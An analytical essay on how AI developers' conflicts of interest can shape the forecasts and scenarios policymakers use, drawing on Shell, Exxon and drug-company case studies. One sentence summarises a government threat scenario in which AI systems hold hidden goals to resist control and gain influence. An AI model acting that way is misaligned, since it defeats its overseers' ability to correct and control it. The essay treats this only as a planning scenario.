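# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write the scenarios that policymakers plan around

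## How a scenario's author can shape what planners consider

Government officials decide what AI work to fund, what to test for and what to regulate partly by reading estimates of when AI systems will match human workers, accounts of what the world could look like in 2030, and lists of the ways AI could cause serious harm. Developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, write a good deal of this material, and other authors often depend on data that only the developers hold. These companies stand to gain or lose a lot from the officials' decisions.

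Other industries have also written about their own futures. Oil companies publish energy scenarios, and drug companies pay for models that help health services judge whether a medicine is worth its price. Researchers have measured how far the results of such sponsored models favour the sponsor. An author's interest is a reason to check a document but does not prove it wrong, since the firm with the most at stake may also know the most. The check has to cover more than false statements, because each choice made before the scenarios are drafted can favour the author even if every sentence is true.

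### Forecasts, scenarios and their relatives

A *forecast* states what will happen, with a date, a probability or both. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes one from users of the prediction website Metaculus. They expected the top score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems do machine-learning research, to reach 1.21 by the end of 2025. A score of 1 marks a strong reference solution. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median in a survey one year earlier was 2060.

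A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Authors usually publish several as a set and attach no probabilities; the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) explains that scenario authors start from plausible assumptions about the future rather than extrapolating from the past. They do not claim that a scenario will happen, so they are harder to hold accountable than forecasters, whose predictions anyone can score once the date has passed.

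A *roadmap* is a company's dated statement of what it intends to build, such as OpenAI's research goals. Others read it as a forecast, and it can help bring about what it describes, an effect called reflexivity. A *threat scenario* describes how AI could cause serious harm, and officials use it to decide what to test for and regulate. "Take-Off", one of the futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), can serve as a threat scenario. In it, leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and they have hidden goals, picked up inadvertently in training, to resist control and gain influence.

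The standard definition of a *conflict of interest* comes from medicine. In a 2009 National Academies report, the US Institute of Medicine described it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. According to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, the conflict is the potential for bias, whether or not any biased act follows. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* limits the problem to people whose judgement others rely on, so having a stake is not enough. Lab researchers who report how much AI already contributes to AI research fit the definition, because forecasters rely on their reports and, as Sarma and colleagues note, these researchers have incentives to emphasise the contribution.

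### Where an interest can enter

Scenario building begins with a question, and its wording affects what planners consider. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, gives a transport example in which a team that asks about the future of the car is likely to miss changes that a team asking about the future of mobility would catch. Similarly, "How should government prepare for far more capable AI by 2030?" assumes that such AI is coming and that the state's job is to get ready. "What limits, if any, should government put on building far more capable AI?" leaves both points open. Wording also affects experts' forecasts, so choosing the question gives an author some control over the date. In the survey that put machines outperforming humans at every task at 2047, the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift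 estimates by ten to 15 years even within one definition.

The builders then list the forces that could change the outcome and sort them by importance and certainty. Forces that are both important and hard to predict become *critical uncertainties*, the axes along which the scenarios differ. Important forces that the builders regard as certain tend to become background that is the same in every scenario, so a reader comparing scenarios has little reason to examine them. A company that is sincerely convinced its models will keep improving fast will put rapid progress in the background.

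CFG published its method in unusual detail, so readers can see what its team left out at this stage. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped the possibility that a leading developer crosses a danger threshold in its own safety policy without having the required safeguards in place. The team reasoned that this would matter mostly through its effects on the mix of developers and on the chance of a treaty. It also dropped public backlash, which it considered a cause of the core factors, and job losses, which it considered a result of them.

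Whoever writes a set of scenarios has to choose the low and high ends of each axis. In the 2026 set from GO-Science, the lowest score for capability still means AI substantially more capable than today's. That may well be right, given how fast AI has been advancing, but a department using the set will never test a policy against a future in which AI stays at today's level. Authors have a reason to raise the low end if they gain from urgency, or to lower the high end if they would rather avoid regulation.

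Nine yes-or-no factors allow 512 combinations, far more than anyone will read. CFG's team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten. It dropped a world in which powerful models that anyone can download cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The omission suits companies that sell access to closed models, but CFG had deliberately kept people with direct industry affiliations out of its expert group. Every scenario builder has to make such cuts, so a single convenient gap is poor evidence of a motive, though a run of gaps that all favour the author is better evidence.

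A scenario's name can also influence planners, and GO-Science warns against giving positive names to preferred scenarios and negative names to others. CFG's endings include "Licensed Utopia", in which AI development follows a steady but controlled path, and "Decentralised Mayhem", in which cyber incidents help to curtail AI development. These names can give readers a favourable impression of licensing before they read past the contents page.

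CFG considered stating how likely its scenarios were and decided against it. That choice is defensible because, as Wheatcroft and colleagues point out, a few scenarios seldom cover everything that could happen, which leaves their probabilities ill-defined. But readers will weigh the scenarios anyway, and without numbers they may give the most weight to the most vivid or detailed one. If probabilities were given, they might be hard to test. One established method is to ask experts about past events whose outcomes they haven't been told, then correct for their errors. Forecasters of human-level AI may do well on short-term questions of that sort, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill carries over to long-term, fuzzy ones.

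A scenario set also shapes what planners think they can change. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of a city considering a heating scheme. The city can only adapt to the wholesale price of electricity, but it may be able to set subsidies for solar panels. If an AI scenario treats the pace of development as also outside planners' control, its accompanying policies will be about adapting, such as retraining workers, testing models and strengthening cyber defence. Planners will not consider slowing development, even though no one has argued against it.

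Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend that an independent party design the scenarios, because planners tend to write familiar futures that they feel able to handle. AI developers are independent of government and have the expertise, but they have a stake in the outcome.

### What one missing future can do

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single deletion can matter. Suppose a government considers three futures (slow progress, steady progress and take-off) and three policies (waiting, staged rules that tighten as AI advances, and licensing a few firms to build advanced AI). It has no probabilities for the futures, so it uses *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss there minus the smallest loss that any available policy would produce in that future. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret across the three futures is smallest. In symbols,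 if f_i(x) is the loss from policy x in future i, it picks the x that minimises max_i [f_i(x) − min_y f_i(y)].

The table gives costs, with regrets in brackets. The last three columns show each policy's worst regret for three versions of the scenario set.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | All three futures | Without slow progress | Without take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
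| Waiting | 0 (0) | 4 (2) | 10 (9) | 9 | 9 | **2** |
| Staged rules | 3 (3) | 2 (0) | 5 (4) | **4** | 4 | 3 |
| Licensing a few firms | 9 (9) | 5 (3) | 1 (0) | 9 | **3** | 9 |

With all three futures in the set, staged rules come out best. If the author leaves out slow progress, licensing comes out best, because slow progress is the only future in which licensing has a high cost. If the author leaves out take-off instead, waiting comes out best. Leaving out steady progress doesn't change the result. None of these omissions changes a cost in the table or requires the author to write anything untrue. A large developer that expects to hold one of the licences would prefer to leave out slow progress, while a developer that wants no rules would prefer to leave out take-off.

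The method generally gives extreme scenarios the most weight. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) studied choices on a continuous scale, such as how much generating capacity to buy, with convex costs, which rise more and more steeply as the choice moves away from the cheapest point. He proved that two scenarios then always determine the result, and the others have no influence unless one of them becomes more extreme than those two. Planners in Great Britain were using the method to decide how much electricity capacity to buy.

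The method also ignores likelihood. Once slow progress is excluded, it selects licensing even if take-off has only a 1 per cent chance. A government that minimised expected cost over all three futures, and thought slow progress and steady progress equally likely, would prefer licensing to staged rules only if it put the probability of take-off above roughly 53 per cent.

The list of policies also matters because, as Zachary points out, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. In the set without slow progress, licensing beats staged rules because its worst regret is 3 and theirs is 4. Adding a subsidy scheme that costs 0 under steady progress and 20 under take-off reverses that result. The scheme's own worst regret is 19, so it will never win, but it lowers the best available cost under steady progress from 2 to 0. This raises licensing's worst regret to 5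 and leaves that of staged rules at 4.

A missing scenario can mislead planners even if they do not calculate regrets. GO-Science advises officials to stress-test a policy against a set of scenarios, and a policy that fails in only one future will pass if the set omits that future.

### Why developers are hard to replace

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but independent scenario writers would need data that the labs hold. Sarma and colleagues think the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. The labs own the most informative evidence on this (internal productivity figures, logs of code changes, analyses of the research process). Outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable, and a lab may hesitate to be the only one to share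 its figures, for fear of competitors and regulators. Even the RAND report relied on the industry for its writing, as language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting, while RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised.

Scholars of *regulatory capture* often worry about this kind of dependence. The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts AI among the sectors most exposed to capture, because it changes quickly, concentrates resources and leaves regulators knowing less than the firms they oversee.

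*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes bad policies that industry did not influence and good policies that industry asked for.

In 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, AI policy experts discussed how companies influence policy. None of them then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews. One interviewee described companies holding workshops for policymakers that frame which harms are important. Information management, in which a company withholds what it knows or releases it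 selectively, came up in nine. An interviewee cited OpenAI's sparse disclosures about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. A company that writes scenarios can do both at once, since it chooses which harms to include and which of its private information to use in support of them.

The interviewer showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered, so the counts reflect expert opinion on a supplied list and do not measure the size of any effect. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Most were also more worried about weak or absent rules than about the barriers to competitors that Stigler's followers emphasise. In the invented example, their main concern would be that industry would steer government toward waiting rather than licensing.

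*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes company submissions to the US government that show how agenda-setting can work. OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of AI regulations could undermine America's leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic warned that failing to meet AI's energy needs would put the country's technological leadership at risk. The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic each contain a small scenario in which the United States falls behind unless the government does what the company asks. Anthropic may be right about electricity, but an official who reads only such submissions will still focus on the risk of losing a race.

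Writers who are independent of AI developers can also present a narrow set of futures. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-like texts, none from an AI developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of human extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants AI to advance unhindered, and the Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on present injustice. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that such stories reduce the range of policies that look viable. However, they read only one text per camp and say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers.

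### Four questions to put to each case

What did the author stand to gain? What was left out? Who relied on the document? Did an independent check agree?

A forecast usually has both benefits and drawbacks for the developer that publishes it. A developer that is raising money benefits from a forecast of rapid progress, but the same forecast may bring regulation that it would rather avoid. Critics could therefore find a motive for any forecast unless they have to name a particular decision, by an investor, a legislature or an agency, and say which way the author would want it to go.

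Every scenario set leaves out most of what could happen, so reviewers need a standard for judging omissions. Two fair standards are what the author knew at the time, where internal records exist, and what other authors writing about the same subject in the same period included.

A citation in a government paper shows that somebody read a scenario, but officials relied on it much more if they took a test, a threshold or a budget from it. A biased scenario did little damage if no one used it.

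The independent check matters most and is the hardest to get. It requires someone with no stake in the result and, ideally, data that did not come from the author. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. If an independent check confirms a forecast, the author's interest gives little reason to discount it. A forecast that nobody outside the company has been able to check remains untested, and the size of the author's interest does not settle whether it is true.

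## Oil companies: Shell's published scenarios and Exxon's unpublished projections

Oil companies have been writing about their own future for more than fifty years. Historians have read some of their archives, and scientists have compared their old projections with what happened, so outsiders can check this industry's work more thoroughly than they can yet check AI developers' work. Royal Dutch Shell made scenarios famous as a planning tool and publishes some of its own for governments to use. Exxon's scientists began projecting global warming in the late 1970s, at first in internal memos, and its executives later told the public that such projections were unreliable.

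### Shell's first scenarios and the 1973 oil shock

In the 1960s Shell planned with forecasts that extended past trends a few years ahead. Turnbull (2022) points out in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that Shell could not use this system to anticipate an event such as the founding of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, in 1960. In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute, where the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn was selling scenario methods to large companies.

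In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson describes two scenarios that Shell adopted. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continues, raw materials stay plentiful and multinational companies dominate world industry by the end of the century. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", producing countries restrict supply, Western governments respond with controls, and the big oil companies decline and disappear, as the coal companies had.

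Wack moved to Shell's London office in 1971. That June he presented three futures for oil to executives: one without surprises, a crisis in which producing countries raised taxes and asserted control over their oil, and one in which coal and nuclear power eventually overtook oil. The executives did little in response. In September 1972 he warned them of a "major discontinuity" in the oil market, which he expected around 1975. In May 1973 his department described the crisis scenario in a report and called on governments to prepare for it. Wack and his colleagues were visiting the governments of oil-consuming countries in October 1973, the month the embargo began, and oil prices went on to quadruple.

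In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits the 1973 set with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. The scenarios prepared managers for a break in supply but badly underestimated the price. In January 1971, Shell's planners could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in any of their scenarios was $6.15. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that he privately gave the company's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, which he says turned out about right.

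The early scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake. They suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business. It sold the stake back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell. Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether they affected operations at all and thinks their fame owes more to business schools and Wack's self-promotion. Turnbull accepts much of this but concludes from Wack's papers that they did influence the company. Jefferson gives specific cases, mostly of Shell holding back. In 1981, for example, he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to persuade Shell's European refining business not to expand. He is not a neutral witness, since he also says that Wack and Newland ignored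 his hunch, formed in 1976, that the Shah of Iran would fall. Still, scenarios probably stopped some bad investments. The figure of billions comes from Shell itself, and testing it would require comparing Shell with rivals that planned without scenarios.

### The political threats behind the scenarios

Andersson doubts that better planning was the main reason Shell kept writing scenarios. In her account, the company faced two threats that reinforced each other. OPEC argued that oil was a limited resource whose price should reflect its future depletion. Then in 1972 the Club of Rome, a group concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, published *The Limits to Growth*, which set off a wider debate about whether natural resources could support continued growth. Both arguments gave governments a reason to intervene in the oil market.

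Scenarios gave Shell a way to picture futures beyond those limits. Andersson finds that set after set of them contrasts a harmonious world of free markets with a declining world under state control. The multinational oil company protects stability in the free-market world and is a casualty in the other. Her best evidence that Shell wanted to steer opinion comes from its Dutch company, whose planners concluded in 1971 that Shell had an interest in replacing the public's rejection of growth with a "constructive and reasonable attitude".

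Jefferson recalls in his memoir that Wack and Newland took the Belle Epoque seriously, while most of the scenario team thought the World of Internal Contradictions more realistic. So the team was not simply advertising the future it preferred. But planners who expected state control had more reason to argue against it, which fits Andersson's account of a company worried about regulation.

The early scenarios left out climate change. Andersson worked from Wack's papers in Oxford and found almost no mention of the effects of burning fossil fuels before the late 1980s. She cautions that the archive neither shows nor rules out an effort by Shell to dismiss early warnings. According to Jefferson, Shell helped fund a scientific workshop on the carbon cycle in 1977 and completed an internal study of the greenhouse effect in November 1985. Shell UK gave climate change a section of its scenario book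 in October 1986, and by 1989 the central planners had a scenario called "Sustainable World", in which environmental pressure restructures the industry. By Jefferson's dates, climate change entered Shell's scenarios within a year of the internal study but about nine years after the workshop.

Shell also took its scenarios to governments. Its chairman discussed them with the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in late 1971. According to Turnbull, former and seconded oil-company staff then brought both the scenario method and a particular idea of energy conservation into British policymaking. Shell wanted Britain to show OPEC that it could manage without using more and more oil, and it hoped that conservation would discourage nationalisation and other interference in its business. An official who assumed that an oil company always wants to sell more oil would therefore have misread the advice.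 Turnbull argues that the idea of conservation changed as it spread. Officials came to believe that a free market would save energy best, and this belief later helped justify privatising Britain's energy industries.

American officials were also interested in Shell's scenarios. When Jefferson and a colleague arrived at the US Federal Energy Agency one morning in March 1975 to present the latest set, staff gathered an audience of nearly 250 within about four hours.

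Singapore's government adopted scenario planning as a method. Peter Ho, a former head of its civil service, says in a 2013 promotional video from Shell that the company played "a very critical role" in helping the government make it a basic tool. Shell chose to publish that testimonial, but Ho was well placed to know how much the company had helped. Teaching a method gives a company less influence than supplying finished scenarios would, because officials can still choose their own question and axes.

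### From Sky to Horizon

Shell's recent public scenarios mostly concern climate policy. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Shell designed its 2018 Sky scenario to meet only the weaker goal. In that scenario, the world still burns fossil fuels in 2100, in an amount equivalent to a quarter of today's energy demand.

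In 2021 Shell published Sky 1.5, a scenario it presented as meeting the 1.5°C goal. In *Shell admits 1.5C climate goal means immediate end to fossil fuel growth*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, Gabbatiss (2023) compared it with an earlier Shell scenario and found that long-term fossil-fuel use and energy demand had not changed. Shell had reached the lower temperature largely by adding trees, over an area approaching that of Brazil. In Sky 1.5, oil production could still grow until the second half of the 2020s and gas production until about 2035. Shell later published a table in which the reforested area, 678 million hectares, exceeded the global technical maximum of 673 million.

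The 2023 set replaced Sky 1.5 with Sky 2050 and added Archipelagos, a world in which governments put energy security ahead of cutting emissions. Shell had previously treated fast-rising energy demand as almost impossible to change. In Sky 2050 it cut its figure for 2050 demand by 23 per cent, from 828 exajoules to 641 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Shell published production figures only at five-year intervals, so Gabbatiss extracted annual values from a chart in the report. In those values, oil output never again exceeds its 2022 level, and gas output had already peaked in 2019.

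Sky 2050 depends heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Shell reduced the area of new forest to 202 million hectares and added machines that capture the gas directly, which use 13 per cent of the world's energy by 2100. Warming stays above 1.5°C for decades before falling to about 1.2°C in 2100. In the net-zero pathway from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, companies open no new oil and gas fields, and warming rises only slightly above 1.5°C. Gabbatiss reports that fossil-fuel use falls by 15 to 30 per cent by 2030 in that pathway and similar ones. In Sky 2050, oil production falls by 2 per cent and gas production by 6 per cent over the same period.

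Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) introduced Surge, in which AI sets off a wave of economic growth, and named the net-zero scenario Horizon. The current set, *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), keeps both, along with the third scenario, Archipelagos. Warming in Archipelagos now reaches 2.5°C in 2100, up from 2.2°C in the 2023 version. In Surge, technology companies build their own energy supply and pay for direct air capture to address their emissions. According to Shell (2026), the world then reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2080 and limits warming to 2°C in 2100. In Horizon, the world reaches net zero in 2050, and warming levels off at about 1.7°C before a large carbon-removal industry brings it back to 1.5°C.

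In the summary of its 2026 scenarios, Shell describes oil demand as growing modestly and declining after 2040, and says gas use could grow by 10 per cent into the 2040s. It does not say which scenarios these statements apply to, although oil and gas use would presumably look rather different in a world that reaches net zero in 2050. S&P Global's *Shell casts doubt on net zero 2050 commitment* (2026) reports that Shell also said the world could use a quarter more energy in 2050 than in 2025.

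In all three of Shell's scenarios, capturing and storing carbon dioxide becomes an industry handling billions of tonnes a year, and trade in liquefied natural gas grows to about 550 million tonnes a year by 2030. The gas figure may be close to certain, because new supply is already on its way. Carbon capture is much less certain. Shell said in 2023 that the work suited the skills of oil and gas companies. A government that relies on these scenarios alone cannot test its climate policy against a future in which carbon capture stays small.

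Officials encounter these scenarios. Shell presented the 2026 set at a symposium of the IEA, OPEC and the International Energy Forum. Shell's Indian company launched a national version at a sustainable-development summit in New Delhi that February, as Mahajan (2026) reports in *Shell Releases India Energy Scenarios Sketch Mapping Three Transition Pathways to 2050*.

### An independent test against the Paris goals

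*Institutional decarbonization scenarios evaluated against the Paris Agreement 1.5 °C goal* (Brecha, Ganti and colleagues, 2022) uses a single peer-reviewed procedure to evaluate six scenarios that the organisations behind them had presented as compatible with the Paris Agreement. Most of the scenarios ended in 2040 or 2050 and covered only carbon dioxide from energy or industry, so the researchers had to fill in the missing years and emissions before estimating temperatures.

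They first aligned every scenario with the same historical emissions for 2010. To extend the shorter ones to 2100, they found where each ranked among the pathways that the UN climate panel had assessed and held it at that rank. They estimated missing gases, such as methane, from the amounts that typically accompany a given level of carbon dioxide in those pathways. They then ran the emissions through a simple climate model with 600 sets of parameters, which produced probabilities for a range of temperatures instead of a single temperature.

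A scenario had to meet three conditions to pass. The chance of exceeding 1.5°C could never rise above 66 per cent and had to be no more than 50 per cent in 2100. The chance of staying below 2°C had to remain close to 90 per cent or higher. Net greenhouse-gas emissions had to reach zero in the second half of the century.

| Scenario | Author's claim | Median peak warming | Highest chance of exceeding 1.5°C | Chance of exceeding 1.5°C in 2100 |
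|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, Sky 1.5 | 1.5°C in 2100, after a high overshoot | 1.81°C | 86% | 60% |
| Equinor, Rebalance | Well below 2°C | 1.73°C | 78% | 64% |
| BP, Rapid | Well below 2°C | 1.73°C | 78% | 61% |
| BP, Net Zero | 1.5°C | 1.65°C | 71% | 36% |
| IEA, Sustainable Development | Well below 2°C | 1.68°C | 73% | 55% |
| IEA, Net Zero by 2050 | 1.5°C without overshoot | 1.56°C | 58% | 18% |

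Only the IEA's net-zero scenario passed. BP's net-zero scenario met the condition for 2100 but overshot too far before then. Sky 1.5 had the highest peak warming of the six scenarios and, by this procedure, would more likely than not miss the temperature that Shell claimed for 2100. The researchers' guesses about missing gases do not explain Sky 1.5's result, because Shell was more open than the others and was the only one to publish emissions of all the major greenhouse gases through to 2100.

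Brecha and colleagues traced the failures mainly to continued use of fossil fuels. Final energy demand in Sky 1.5 was 50 per cent higher than in scenarios that met the Paris goals. Each unit of that energy produced about 40 per cent as much carbon dioxide as in 2010, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in those scenarios. But Shell did not play down renewables. Wind and solar supplied 60 to 65 per cent of electricity in 2050 in Sky 1.5 and in the BP and IEA net-zero scenarios, compared with about 45 per cent in academic pathways with little or no overshoot.

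All four oil-company scenarios failed the test, which gives some support to the suspicion of bias. However, one of the IEA's two scenarios also failed, and the sample is far too small to measure a tendency. The IEA's net-zero scenario passed only narrowly, and would have moved into the high-overshoot category under one alternative way of estimating the missing gases.

Other institutions have used Shell's scenarios. The UN climate panel included one in the database for its 2018 report on 1.5°C, along with Shell's own assessment of the resulting temperature. In 2021 a court in The Hague drew on scenarios from Shell and the IEA when it ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeal court set the order aside in 2024. The first ruling shows that a company cannot stop others from using its scenarios against it.

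### Whether the scenarios make continued production look normal

Critics say Shell's scenarios make continued oil and gas production seem natural. Olivier Bois von Kursk of the International Institute for Sustainable Development said this even of Sky 2050. He told Gabbatiss that production in the scenario falls more slowly than existing fields run down, so companies would need to develop new ones, a finding that "would support Shell's interests". David Hone, Shell's chief climate adviser, replied that Sky 2050 showed the fastest reductions the company could see for this decade.

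Shell generally replies that its scenarios describe possible worlds, based on incomplete information, and are not predictions, plans or statements of what should happen. It says they may influence its strategy as one input among many, and it warns investors not to rely on them. It also maintains that only governments can create the framework for meeting the Paris goals.

Shell's conduct confirms that its scenarios are not its plans. In March 2023, the month Shell released Sky 2050, its chief executive, Wael Sawan, said that cutting oil and gas production was "not healthy". Shell now wants to add the equivalent of a million barrels of oil and gas a day by 2030, according to S&P Global. Officials would learn more about oil companies' intentions from their production strategies than from their scenarios. *The 2022 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2022) found that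 the strategies of the eight largest listed companies would take their emissions above a share compatible with 1.5°C of warming, by 39 per cent in 2030 and 87 per cent in 2040.

The reply does not settle whether the scenarios affect what readers regard as normal. Shell calls Surge and Archipelagos plausible and describes the assumptions behind Horizon as technically possible "but not necessarily plausible". A planner who accepts those labels will prepare for warming of 2 to 2.5°C and may treat Horizon, the only scenario in which governments meet the 1.5°C goal, as a thought experiment. Shell may well be right about the odds, but the scenario it labels least plausible is also the one in which its main products lose their market fastest, so its judgement is worth checking with someone who does not sell those products.

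Shell's revisions are the best evidence both for and against the view that its scenarios served its business interests. Sky 1.5 relied on more forest than the planet could hold, an error that allowed oil and gas production to keep growing in the scenario. Two years later Shell corrected the error and published a pathway closer to independent research, while its chief executive was arguing for more production. Shell would have had little reason to publish the correction if the scenarios had existed only to support that argument.

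### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon did its own climate research and did it well. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for projections of future temperature. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that Exxon's scientists had reproduced.

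The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They counted it as consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Their first measure was warming per decade. But a model can get this right by luck, for example by assuming too much carbon dioxide and too little sensitivity to it. They therefore also compared the warming with the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that human activity adds to the climate system:

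implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the amount a doubling of carbon dioxide adds. The result is the warming a doubling would bring, so models with different emissions assumptions can be compared fairly.

Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with observations on the first measure and 12 on the second. Some documents gave high, central and low versions of the same projection. When each graph or table was counted only once, ten of 12 were consistent on the first measure and nine on the second. The four consistency rates range from 63 to 83 per cent.

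Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's error with the error from assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one that is no more accurate than assuming no warming scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent on both measures, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72 and 75 per cent. An earlier assessment of 18 academic and government projections found an average of 69 per cent. Exxon's scientists projected average warming of 0.20°C per decade and the independent scientists 0.19°C, a difference well within the margin of error.

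In public, Exxon's executives described the science very differently. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to tell what 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would do compared with 450. A confidential Exxon briefing from 1982 had put the difference at about 1.3°C of additional warming. Company scientists had also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, with a median estimate of 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the UN climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect. Yet in 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited any judgement of the human role in recent climate change.

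Exxon's interest seems to have influenced what executives later chose to say rather than the research itself. Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide for the company in the late 1970s, says in Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming* that Exxon did not try to steer his team's work.

### Exxon's response

Exxon spokesman Todd Spitler said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying Exxon's research had led to more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. He also said that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. According to Michigan Public (2023), he gave his statement before the study appeared, and the company had not addressed the study's specifics.

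This defence is partly sound. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon did not hide all of its climate science, and the study confirms that its scientists kept pace with their peers. But if they did, Exxon's chief executives had no basis in the company's own research for calling the models speculation.

Oreskes and Supran, who co-wrote the study, have interests too. Oreskes did 3.5 hours of paid consulting in 2017 for a law firm that represents plaintiffs suing oil companies, and Exxon had earlier accused her of failing to disclose a conflict of interest. She and Supran have given expert input to some of the lawsuits. The study's catalogue record lists the Rockefeller Family Fund among its funders. Anyone can check the study's numbers, because the memos and the temperature records are public.

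Shell slanted a document that everyone could read, and Brecha and colleagues used published figures to test it the following year. Exxon's memos stayed inside the company until journalists began to uncover them in 2015, more than thirty years after the 1982 briefing. Even a careful reader of Exxon's public statements could not have learned what the memos contained. Governments could get the same projections from academic scientists, but they did not know that Exxon's own scientists agreed. AI developers' internal figures on how much AI speeds up their research have no comparable outside source, so withholding them could leave governments without the forecast itself.

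## Drug companies: cost-effectiveness models and pandemic plans

Drug companies also write forecasts that governments use to decide which medicines to buy. In many countries, a company that wants a health service to pay for a new medicine must submit a cost-effectiveness model along with its trial results. Officials and outside economists see these models, whereas Exxon could keep its projections in internal memos. Journals have also published thousands of them, enough for researchers to measure *sponsorship bias*, the tendency of funded studies to favour the funder. Pandemic planning is a less clear-cut case. Scientists with paid ties to drug makers helped write both the threat scenario and the advice on how to prepare for it.

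### How a model turns a short trial into a long forecast

A trial may follow patients for two years, while a medicine's costs and benefits can last for the rest of their lives. A cost-effectiveness model fills in the missing years. Its builders typically divide patients among a few states, such as stable, in hospital and dead. They estimate from the trial how likely patients are to move between states each month, then run the process forward for decades, once with the new treatment and once with the existing one. They weight each year of life by its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health, so a year in full health counts as one *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. The result is a single figure:

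cost per QALY gained = (cost with new treatment − cost with old) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with old)

A low figure means good value. In England, committees at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compare the figure with a threshold range when deciding whether the health service should fund a medicine. *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, by analysts at Remap Consulting, gives the range as £20,000 to £30,000 before 1 April 2026 and £25,000 to £35,000 since then.

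An invented example shows how much depends on the years after the trial. Suppose a new treatment costs £18,000 more than the old one and, in a two-year trial, improves patients' quality of life by 0.1 a year. Patients live for eight years after the trial whichever treatment they had. The whole extra cost is paid at the start. Real models discount later benefits, but this example counts them in full to keep the arithmetic simple.

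| Benefit after the trial | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 0.2 | £90,000 |
| Fades steadily to nothing over eight years | 0.6 | £30,000 |
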